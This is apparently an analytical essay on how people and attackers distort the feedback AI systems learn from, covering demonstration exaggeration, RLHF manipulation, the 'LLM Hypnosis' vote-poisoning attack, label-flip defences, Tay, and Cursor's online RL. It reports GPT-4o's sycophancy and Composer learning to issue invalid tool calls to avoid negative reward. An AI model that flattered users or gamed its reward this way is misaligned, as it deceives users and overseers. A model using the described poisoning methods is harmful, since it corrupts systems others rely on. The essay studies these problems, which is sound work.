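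The others may exaggerate too. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo demonstrate how bright the office lights should be on a scale from 0 to 1, and their ideal levels are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. If they demonstrate these levels honestly, the average is 0.4. By the formula, Cleo should demonstrate 3 × 0.9 − 0.3 = 2.4, so she chooses the maximum, 1. Ana should then demonstrate 3 × 0.1 − 1.2 = −0.9, so she chooses the minimum, 0. Ben should demonstrate 3 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.4, so he also chooses 0. The average is now 1/3. Ana and Ben would like the room darker and Cleo would like it brighter, but none of them can improve the result because each is already at a limit of the scale.

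If each person's discomfort is the squared distance from their ideal, the group's total discomfort rises only from 0.38 to 0.39, because the exaggerations largely cancel out. But the assistant's estimates of each person's preferences become much less accurate. For example, it now has evidence that Ben wants complete darkness, which will matter if it ever sets the lights for him alone.

When three people exaggerate against each other, the average always ends up at the median of five numbers: 1/3, 2/3 and the three people's ideal levels. An assistant that used this median rule directly, instead of averaging, would give people no reason to exaggerate.

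### Computing the best distortion

A robot's demonstration is usually a long sequence of moves. With four possible moves at each of 40 steps, there are 4⁴⁰ sequences, or about 10²⁴, far too many to try one by one. Researchers who study voting have hoped that this kind of difficulty would protect some systems, because people can't carry out a manipulation they can't compute.

Fickinger and colleagues show that feature matching doesn't have this protection. Their method describes a demonstration by the probability of being in each place and making each move at each step, instead of listing sequences. On a grid of 30 squares with four moves and 40 steps, that takes 30 × 4 × 40 = 4,800 numbers. The numbers must match the starting position, and the probability of leaving a square must equal the probability of having arrived there one step earlier. Feature counts are weighted sums of these numbers,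 so the squared distance from the target has no false low points where a solver could get stuck. Standard solvers find the minimum in polynomial time, which means the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

The paper claims slightly more than this argument proves. The solution may be a mixture of routes, such as an even chance of taking either of two, that reaches the target only on average, but a single demonstration has to follow one route. If features can take any numerical value, finding the best single route can be as hard as finding numbers in a list that add up to a given total, a problem with no known polynomial-time method. In practice, though, a route that comes close to the target will often be good enough for someone who wants to mislead the assistant.

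### The gridworld experiments

In the earlier 2020 paper, Fickinger and colleagues tested such a solver on a five-by-six grid with three features. Two simulated humans each gave one demonstration of 40 steps. The assistant pooled the demonstrations, inferred a single reward function and acted to maximise it. The first human's preferences and demonstration were fixed. The second human valued the three features at 0.9, 1 and 0, and the solver looked for this human's best reply, counting both the reward from the demonstration and the demonstration's effect on the assistant.

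The second human did best by being honest when the first human valued only the first feature, but when the first human valued only the third, the solver found a distorted demonstration that did better than an honest one. A likely reason is that the second human also values the first feature, so an assistant that pursues it needs little correction. The second human gains nothing from time the assistant spends on the third feature.

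The later paper varied the demonstration weight β while the first human stayed honest. Once β exceeded about 100, the second human became honest too, and the welfare from the assistant's behaviour rose significantly. This figure is hard to compare with the β thresholds in theory, which are based on weighing reward against reward. The solver weighs the reward from the demonstration against a squared distance between feature counts, which quickly becomes large. If a distortion halves the distance from 20 to 10, the squared distance falls by 300. If the same distortion loses 10 points of reward, the human does better by being honest only when β is above 30. The threshold of about 100 therefore partly reflects the units in which the solver measures success.

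The experiments show that a human can gain from distortion in one small environment, but they do not show how often this would happen elsewhere. The solver is also approximate, because it assumes that the assistant will reproduce the average features. The assistant in the earlier paper instead maximises the reward it has learned, and may go further in one direction than either human did.

The strongest assumption is that the second human knows exactly what the first has demonstrated. Suppose Ana wants 10 kitchen visits but demonstrates 18 because she expects Ben to demonstrate 2. If he demonstrates 6 instead, the robot makes 12 visits, which is 2 too many. If she had been honest, it would have made 8, which is 2 too few, so exaggerating gained her nothing. If Ben had agreed with her and demonstrated 10, the robot would have made 14 visits when she exaggerated and 10 if she had been honest.

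### Groups that want a language model to suit them

Experiments with language models involve two kinds of manipulator. A participant wants the model to serve their own preferences, as Ana does with the robot, and has no reason to push it past the point they like best. An attacker wants the model to say something false or do something harmful, whether or not they use it themselves.

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) simulates two groups of participants in each of two tasks. In one task, one group wanted a chatbot to be harmless and the other wanted it to be funny. In the other task, one group cared most that summaries were good and the other that they were faithful to the original. The ratio of the groups' sizes was 3:7, 5:5 or 7:3. The developer chose the version of Llama-2 7B, a language model from 2023, that had the highest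 total reward for the groups minus a penalty for differing from the original model.

The researchers tried two lies. A group could claim to have more members than it had, or it could exaggerate its preferences by subtracting part of the other group's reward from its own. Both lies raised the group's real reward when there were no payments.

The second lie can be powerful. If the groups are equally large and honest, harmlessness and humour get equal weight. If the harmlessness group instead reports one and a half times its own reward minus half the humour group's, the total gives harmlessness three times the weight of humour. If it reports twice its own reward minus all of the humour group's, humour gets no weight. These results assume that the developer doesn't rescale the reports. The group also needs to know what the other group wants, as the second human did in the gridworld. Claiming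 three times as many members would also give harmlessness three times the weight, without requiring that knowledge.

Sun and colleagues also proved that some lies benefit a group whatever the other groups report. A group that likes some answers more than others, but gets at least a little reward from all of them, can gain by understating the value of its least favourite answer. Training adjusts the probability of every answer, so even a small lie can shift the model slightly, whereas a lie doesn't change the outcome of a vote that isn't close.

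With payments similar to those in the VCG mechanism, each group did best by being honest in all the settings Sun and colleagues report. Calculating these payments requires training an extra model without each group. To avoid this, they suggest using saved versions from the main training run or shorter runs. They simplified their experiment by picking the best from a fixed set of blends of two models instead of training a new model for every lie. The "groups" were reward models, so the experiment shows that a group can benefit from such lies but not that people would tell them.

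Individual users who rate answers on a numerical scale have the same incentive. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, give the example of someone who rates an answer 0 or 10 to pull the average towards their real opinion. If nine people rate an answer 5 and Ana thinks it deserves 7, she can raise the average from 5.2 to 5.5 by giving it 10. Hao and Duan simulated labellers with randomly generated preferences, and they don't report how much a labeller gains by exaggerating.

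A labeller who only marks the better of two answers can't give extreme scores, but can still exaggerate by choosing more consistently, as Ana could by taking more care over her pulls. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* proves that labellers can't exaggerate this way when they make no random choices. Under the paper's assumptions, RLHF then approaches a strategyproof rule that decides each issue by a separate vote. This result can't hold for every set of answers, because Ana gained under the Borda count by reversing two labels even though nobody's labels were noisy.

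People can also coordinate their data. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) describes experiments with a language model that sorts résumés by occupation. Members of two groups add their group's shared signal to their résumés and change the résumés' labels in the training data. Each group wants the model to assign later résumés with its signal to an occupation it has chosen, and is indifferent to how the model sorts other résumés.

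Participants can sometimes distort a system without giving false labels. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) examines LMArena, a website that ranks language models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. The paper simulates an attempt to raise one model's rank by adding copies of real votes on prompts in the language where that model did best compared with its rivals. The simulations added as many as 10,000 votes, or about 10 percent of the dataset. Each copy repeats a real person's judgment, so the distortion comes entirely from which prompts get more votes. If developers later use the same prompts to test new models, the tests will also favour models similar to the promoted one. Developers who choose the prompts themselves, as they usually do with paid labellers, are less exposed to this.

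### An attacker with nothing but votes

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, studied an attacker who can only write prompts and vote on the model's answers, as an ordinary user can. The attacker approves answers that contain a chosen falsehood or bad habit and rejects the others. In the main experiments, the researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 2,000 pieces of feedback, 200 from the attacker and the rest from a public dataset. They then asked the model ordinary questions on the same subject.

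| What the attacker promoted | How often the model chose it over a correct alternative | How often it appeared in free answers |
|---|---|---|
| A claim about a made-up animal | 5% before, up to 65% after | No effect with this much feedback |
| False financial news | 34% before, 81% after | No effect with this much feedback |
| An insecure way of writing code | 53% after | 60% after |

The model's scores on a general test hardly changed, so a developer who checked only such scores would miss the attack.

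The free answers are closer to how people use a chatbot, and the attack mostly failed to spread false facts in them. Even when the attacker supplied 5,000 of the 10,000 pieces of feedback, the falsehood appeared in only 16 percent of free answers. The insecure code spread more easily, perhaps because the model could already write it and the feedback only had to make it do so more often.

The training method also made a large difference. The method behind the results in the table learns from individual votes for or against an answer. Hillel and colleagues repeated the experiment on the made-up animal with *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers without first fitting a reward function. The model then chose the false claim only about 11 percent of the time and gave it in 5 percent of free answers. They call the effects of the two methods comparable, which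 seems to understate the difference.

Their most worrying result is that the model still chose the false financial news 73 percent of the time when the attacker's 100 votes were mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones. If training averaged all the feedback, one vote in a hundred should barely matter. The researchers suggest that the ordinary votes don't cancel the attacker's because they are about other things. Ana's lie about emoji worked for the same reason. N in the feature-matching formula should therefore count only the people whose demonstrations are informative about the relevant feature. On an obscure subject, that might be one person, even if the system has many users.

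These experiments used openly available models without the safeguards a company might add. A hundred votes from one account for the same unusual claim might be easy to notice.

The theory of honest reporting helps less against attackers than against participants. A strategyproof rule gives people a reason to reveal what they want, but if an attacker wants the model to spread a falsehood, a rule that maximises social welfare will treat this as another preference to satisfy. The developer has to decide that some wishes don't count, and the bandit model doesn't represent that decision.

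### Telling false labels from unusual ones

Many defences against bad labels assume that the errors are random. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tests a version of DPO that gives less weight to labels that seem unreliable. The researchers trained a small language model on 19,852 comparisons, with 10, 20 or 30 percent of the labels reversed at random. A judge preferred the resulting models 53 to 55 percent of the time over a model trained by ordinary DPO on the original labels. This figure didn't fall as the share of reversed labels rose, so part of the advantage probably doesn't come from correcting them. Reversed labels received 26 to 51 percent of the total reduction in weight, and unchanged labels received the rest.

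Random mistakes push the model in many directions and partly cancel out, but someone who lies deliberately pushes it consistently in one direction. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) addresses deliberate mislabelling. Reversing a label changes its pull on the model during DPO by an amount that doesn't depend on the model's current state, so developers can calculate which labels would have the most influence if reversed. One proposed defence removes the K most influential comparisons before training, and another reduces their weight. The paper bounds the remaining damage from any K reversed labels, including the damage from discarding good data.

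Neither defence shows why a labeller gave an unusual answer. As with Ben's thermostat record, an honest person with rare preferences may give exactly the labels that a liar would, so discarding influential labels can remove the honest person's labels along with the liar's.

A large shift in a model's behaviour does not show that anyone has lied. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of identical models on simulated feedback based on real survey answers. One model in each pair learned from simulated users who were 90 percent Democrats and 10 percent Republicans, and the other learned from the opposite mix. The simulated users expressed the preferences found in the surveys and did not try to mislead.

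The researchers then asked both models 160 new questions on which the parties differ widely. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, the two models chose different answers to 41 percent of them, compared with 21 percent for GPT-OSS-20B and 12 percent for Mistral-7B. In all five runs with each model, the average difference went in the expected political direction. Some of the disagreement may be due to chance, because the researchers didn't train pairs on the same mix of users in this experiment. With gentler training, the two models disagreed on fewer than 4 percent of the questions for both Qwen and Mistral.

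In a smaller experiment with one run per condition, Törnberg and colleagues gradually replaced each model's own feedback with feedback from the whole population. Disagreement fell from 32 percent to 4 percent. This suggests that pooling feedback can prevent most of the separation. It also means people can influence a model without lying, by joining the users who train it. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the influence extended to subjects that the researchers had left out of the training feedback.

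Honest feedback can also encourage harm. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) includes a case from real chat logs in which a user got around a model's safety rules and then praised its answers. The praise may well have been sincere, and if so, even a perfect test of honesty would not exclude it.

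## What people do in experiments and in deployed systems

The simulated users in these experiments distorted their feedback because researchers programmed them to. Real people may not realise that a system is learning from them, or may not think that influencing the result is worth the trouble.

### People who teach by demonstration

In theory, the person making paperclips and staples should give up a little reward to teach the machine. Ho, Littman and colleagues asked in *Showing versus Doing* (2016) whether people actually change their behaviour when they know someone will learn from it.

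In the first experiment, 60 people recruited online moved around a grid with three possible goals. They all knew which goal was right. One group earned a bonus for reaching it. The other group earned a bonus that depended on how well a partner, who didn't know the right goal, did after watching their moves.

Someone heading for the top right corner can go right first or up first. Going right first looks for a while like heading for the goal in the bottom right corner, so going up first is clearer. In the paper's model, a teacher chooses each path with a probability proportional to

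(the observer's confidence in the true goal after seeing that path)^α

where α measures how hard the teacher tries to be clear. Suppose there are only two paths, and an observer would be 80 percent sure of the goal after one and 60 percent sure after the other. A teacher with α = 1 takes the clearer path 57 percent of the time, and one with α = 5 takes it 81 percent of the time.

For the two goals where the model predicted a difference, people who were teaching took the clearer path an average of 1.82 times out of 3, compared with 1.05 for the others. The model hadn't predicted that the teachers would also swerve more on the way to the third goal. Ho and colleagues suggest that the teachers may have swerved to signal that they were heading straight for it. An assistant that assumed the model was right could easily misread this signal.

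The second experiment, with another 60 people, used a grid of coloured tiles. Each of three colours was either safe or lost the demonstrator 2 points, and the demonstrators knew which colours were safe. People who were only playing took efficient routes to the goal, while those who were teaching made detours over several safe colours and sometimes went back and forth between them. A standard learning algorithm inferred the tiles' values more accurately from the teachers' routes than from the players', even though it assumed that everyone was just playing.

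However, people lost only time by taking these detours. Safe tiles were worth 0 points whatever their colour, and the bonuses in the first experiment didn't depend on the length of the path. The results show that people adapt a demonstration to a learner when doing so doesn't reduce their reward, but not how much reward they would give up to do it. The teachers also shared in their partner's success, so they had no reason to mislead anyone.

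In a later paper, Ho, Cushman and colleagues argue that demonstrations of this kind rely on a shared understanding that the person means to convey something. A pause, repetition or exaggeration can then itself convey meaning. That understanding is hard to maintain when people's interests conflict. If Ben sets the thermostat to 24 degrees, he may be trying to show that warmth matters a lot to him or to pull the average away from Ana. An assistant that always treated exaggeration as emphasis would reward both.

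### Listeners who steer their own recommendations

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, studied people who had a selfish reason to influence an algorithm. They built a music player with buttons for liking, disliking and skipping songs, and recruited 750 people online. They analysed data from 657, after removing those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved very unusually. Each person listened for two five-minute sessions. The player chose songs at random for everyone, so differences in behaviour between groups couldn't come from the algorithm's choice of songs.

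The researchers varied two things:

- They told half the participants that an algorithm would learn their taste and recommend songs to them at the end. They told the other half that the study would learn what the general population likes.
- Before the second session, they told some people that the algorithm would now pay more attention to likes and dislikes, and others that it would pay more attention to listening time. A third group got no such information.

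People told that likes and dislikes mattered used them on 2.9 more songs than people given no information, while people told that listening time mattered used them on 3.0 fewer. The first group rated an average of 11.7 songs and the second 6.4, a ratio of about 1.8 (the paper's abstract gives 1.9). Listening time changed little. The group told that it mattered seemed to vary it more from song to song, as someone might to make a preference obvious, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

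The promise of personal recommendations also led people to rate 3.6 more songs, skip 3.0 more within the first five seconds, and listen to each song for a little under a fifth less time on average. They may have sacrificed some enjoyment to give the algorithm more information. The increase in ratings was larger among people who used music services more than once a week (4.7 songs) than among those who used them less (1.5), which makes sense if frequent listeners care more about good recommendations.

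Cen and colleagues call all this strategic behaviour, meaning that people adapt to what they believe about the algorithm in order to get better recommendations later. This covers more than lying, since someone who rates more songs because ratings count may be completely sincere. The experiment can't show how many ratings were false, because nobody knows what the participants really thought of the songs.

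One result also fits the strategic explanation badly. In the paper's model, someone who expects no recommendations has no reason to care how the algorithm works, so the information about likes and listening time should have mattered more to people who expected recommendations. Cen and colleagues were surprised to find no strong evidence of this, and suggest that people may bring habits from services such as Spotify. Another possibility is that some participants did what the instructions seemed to call for. Cen and colleagues reply that people also changed behaviour that the instructions hadn't mentioned, such as giving fewer ratings after hearing about listening time. This is reasonable, but telling people that one thing matters more may suggest that the others matter less. The effect of promising recommendations seems to be the stronger evidence, since each person saw only one version of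 that promise.

In a survey afterwards, some participants did describe giving false signals. One gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song that they hated, because they wanted to hear similar bands. That is a distorted choice meant to help the algorithm, like making one paperclip and one staple. Another said they clicked "like" on YouTube videos they disliked and "dislike" on ones they enjoyed, to stop the algorithm from pigeonholing them. Others avoided clicking on things that interested them, or used a private window or a second account.

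About 47 percent of participants described strategic behaviour on the platforms they normally use. This figure is rough because ChatGPT classified their written answers over ten sessions, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The question also gave examples of strategic behaviour, which may have encouraged people to report some.

The response also varied by age. The promise of recommendations led participants under 35 to make 5.6 more quick skips, but older participants only 1.3 more. An assistant that interpreted every skip the same way would misjudge one of the groups, much as the assistant mistook Ben's haste for indifference.

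None of these listeners had to share their recommendations. The people who heard that the study was about the general population contributed to a common pool, and they rated fewer songs. But they expected nothing back from the pool, so this result doesn't show that sharing a system makes people less strategic. Ana, by contrast, shares an assistant with Ben and has to eat the lunches it chooses. The closest work in which people's choices affect one another is on voting, and Kavner and Xia found that earlier experiments were inconclusive about whether strategic votes help or harm a group.

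### Tay, and whether work accounts would have saved it

Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in March 2016. At the launch, Fortune (2016) reported that Tay would get smarter as more people talked to it and would record conversations to tailor its replies to particular people. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reported that within hours Tay was repeating racially and politically charged messages and eventually producing its own.

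A Microsoft spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". The next day Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice president in charge of research, apologised for the tweets and wrote that they didn't represent how the company had designed Tay. The spokesperson's statement is direct evidence that users meant to change the chatbot's behaviour, but it comes from a company with a reason to blame them and doesn't give the number of people who took part.

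Fickinger and colleagues see three problems in the Tay case. Users knew they could influence the chatbot. They mostly wanted entertainment, while Microsoft mainly wanted Tay to imitate a normal person. And the users disagreed among themselves, so the pranksters sent many extreme messages to get their way. Fickinger and colleagues compare the extreme messages to the exaggeration that feature matching encourages, as when Ana demonstrates 18 kitchen visits because she wants the robot to make 10.

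This comparison seems only partly right. Ana would be unhappy if the robot really made 18 visits, but nothing in Microsoft's statement suggests that the pranksters wanted a mildly offensive chatbot and exaggerated to get one. If they wanted Tay to be as offensive as possible, their messages accurately showed what they wanted, and they were attackers of the kind that rules for honest reporting can't stop.

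The paper's claim that learning from work accounts would have prevented the problem is untested, since its experiments involved only simulated humans on a grid. Using work accounts would give people more to lose by sending offensive messages, but it would also affect whether they knew they were teaching a chatbot. Someone writing an ordinary message to a colleague isn't trying to train one, and messages written before anyone had heard of Tay couldn't have been attempts to manipulate it, even if sending them had no consequences. So if Tay had behaved well after learning from work accounts, this wouldn't show that the consequences of giving false demonstrations were the reason.

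The claim also covers only what Tay learned from, not whom it talked to. A chatbot that repeats what someone types can be led to say almost anything, whatever its training data. If Tay had learned from work accounts but replied to anonymous users on Twitter, those users could still have got it to parrot them. To prevent this, Microsoft would have had to restrict who could talk to Tay or what it could repeat.

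Finally, Microsoft wanted Tay to be amusing and to sound like a young American, and office messages are probably a poor source for that. Learning from work accounts would likely have reduced the racism that Tay picked up from its users, but also made Tay a different product. The prediction that the problem "would not have occurred" is too strong.

### Thumbs-up buttons and flattery

OpenAI has described a failure to which users' feedback contributed, with no sign of a prank. In April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, that made the model *sycophantic*. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release.

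OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this came about. During training, several reward signals score each answer, and the model learns to give answers with a high combined score. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

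A small example shows how a new signal can do this. (The numbers are invented, since OpenAI didn't publish its own.)

| | Main signal | Thumbs signal |
|---|---|---|
| Candid answer | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Flattering answer | 0.5 | 0.9 |

If the thumbs signal has weight *w* and the main signal has weight 1 − *w*, the candid answer scores 0.8 − 0.4*w* and the flattering one scores 0.5 + 0.4*w*. The candid answer scores higher when *w* is below 0.375. Above that, training favours the flattering answer, even though the main signal still rates the candid one higher by the same margin as before.

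OpenAI doesn't suggest that anyone pressed the buttons strategically, and people had little reason to. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, so one person's rating could hardly change the model. The simplest explanation is that people honestly approved of answers they liked. OpenAI wrote in its first post on the subject, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Someone who gets praise for a bad plan may enjoy the answer when they rate it and regret it a month later. The bandit model can't represent this problem, because each arm always gives a person the same reward and the person knows what it is.

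The cause isn't certain. OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment", and the update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and more recent data. No published experiment separates the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from the effects of the other changes.

OpenAI's checks before the release had a related weakness. The company gave the new model to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how much they used it. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups is likely to do well on such a test even if it has become worse in other ways. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the positive results and released it. Cen and colleagues also warn that if a new algorithm gets more clicks in a test like this, people may like its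 suggestions better, or they may like them less and be clicking more to correct it.

In response, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose among several personalities, since "a single default can't capture every preference". Offering several personalities, like giving Ana and Ben separate thermostats, reduces the conflict between people who want different styles. It doesn't remove the pull towards flattery, because a person could still choose or train a flattering assistant.

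ChatGPT also sometimes shows two answers and asks the user which is better. Cai and Li point out that users have no incentive to choose carefully, and that the usual checks on paid labellers don't work on them. A company can give a labeller a question with a known answer, or ask the same question twice, but users write their own prompts. The bandit assistant had an easier task, because it could ask Ana to pull again.

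### Suggestions that people accept or reject at work

The code editor Cursor learns from signals that are part of people's work. While a programmer types, a model called Tab predicts the next change, and the programmer can accept it by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company trains the model on these decisions. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns the model 0.75 points, a rejected one loses it 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a suggestion has a probability *p* of being accepted, the expected reward for showing it is

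0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model should show a suggestion only if the user is more than 25 percent likely to accept it. Cursor releases a new version and collects the data for the next training step within two hours. The model that resulted made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, the total number of accepted suggestions stayed about the same (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The improvement therefore came mainly from leaving out suggestions that people didn't want.

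This is close to the situation Fickinger and colleagues hoped for, in which people reveal their preferences through work they would do anyway. A programmer who accepts a bad suggestion gets unwanted code in their file, and one who rejects a good suggestion has to type the code themselves. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain don't discuss whether anyone gives false signals.

Giving a false signal takes little effort, though. Someone could accept a suggestion and delete it a few seconds later, and the simplified version of the reward would still count this as an acceptance. A more likely reason for honesty is that a single user has almost no influence. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. A programmer who triggers 2,000 of them accounts for one in 200,000, so even a full day of false signals would probably make no difference that the programmer could notice.

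In March 2026, Cursor described a similar method for Composer, a model that carries out larger programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company turns users' reactions into rewards and can release a new version every five hours. In a comparative test with real users, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28 percent, and the share of users who sent a dissatisfied follow-up message fell by 3.13 percent.

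One of these two measures would be much easier to fake than the other. A programmer could make a good edit look bad just by writing a complaint, but to make a bad edit look good, they would have to leave it in the project, where it could keep causing errors.

Jackson and colleagues report gaming by the model, Composer. The developers initially discarded training examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a software tool. Composer then learned to make invalid requests on tasks where it was likely to fail, because this avoided a negative reward. The developers fixed the problem by counting such requests as failures. They argue that real users make this kind of cheating harder to get away with, because users want to get things done. That seems right when users share a goal, but the argument doesn't account for users who want different things.

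The company is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. These may suit each organisation better, but they would increase each person's influence. In a team of 20 who use the model equally, one programmer supplies 5 percent of the signals. A programmer who wanted their coding style to spread to colleagues might then find it worthwhile to complain about good edits in other styles. There is no evidence that anyone has done this, but such a team would resemble Ana and Ben's office much more than ChatGPT's users do.

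The table compares what a person gives up by sending a false signal in each case. These losses are inferred from how each system works, since none of the companies measured them.

| System | Signal | What a false signal costs the person | Whose results it can change | Evidence of intent to steer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental music player | Likes and dislikes | One click, and perhaps worse recommendations | Their own | Group differences and survey answers |
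| Tay | Messages | Little on an anonymous account | Everyone's | Microsoft's statement |
| ChatGPT | Thumbs up or down | One click | Everyone's | None reported |
| Cursor Tab | Accepting or rejecting code | A few seconds of deleting or typing | Everyone's | None reported |
| Composer | Keeping an edit | Unwanted code in the project | Everyone's | None reported |

Intent is clearest where people could expect to see a result, either in their own recommendations or in a chatbot's immediate replies. This fits the theory, in which a false signal is worthwhile only if it changes the outcome. But the cases differ in many other ways, and companies may not report manipulation even if they notice it.

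More platform records wouldn't settle the matter because, as Cen and colleagues point out, they mix what people think of the content with what they believe about the algorithm. A false acceptance in Cursor's records looks the same as a sincere one. The music experiment could separate the two influences because the researchers changed what people believed about the algorithm while choosing the songs at random. However, neither that experiment nor those by Ho and colleagues tested the bandit game with several people, in which everyone's choices teach one assistant that then acts for all of them. The prediction that Ana will stop exaggerating once her own lunches matter enough therefore still rests on theorems and simulations.
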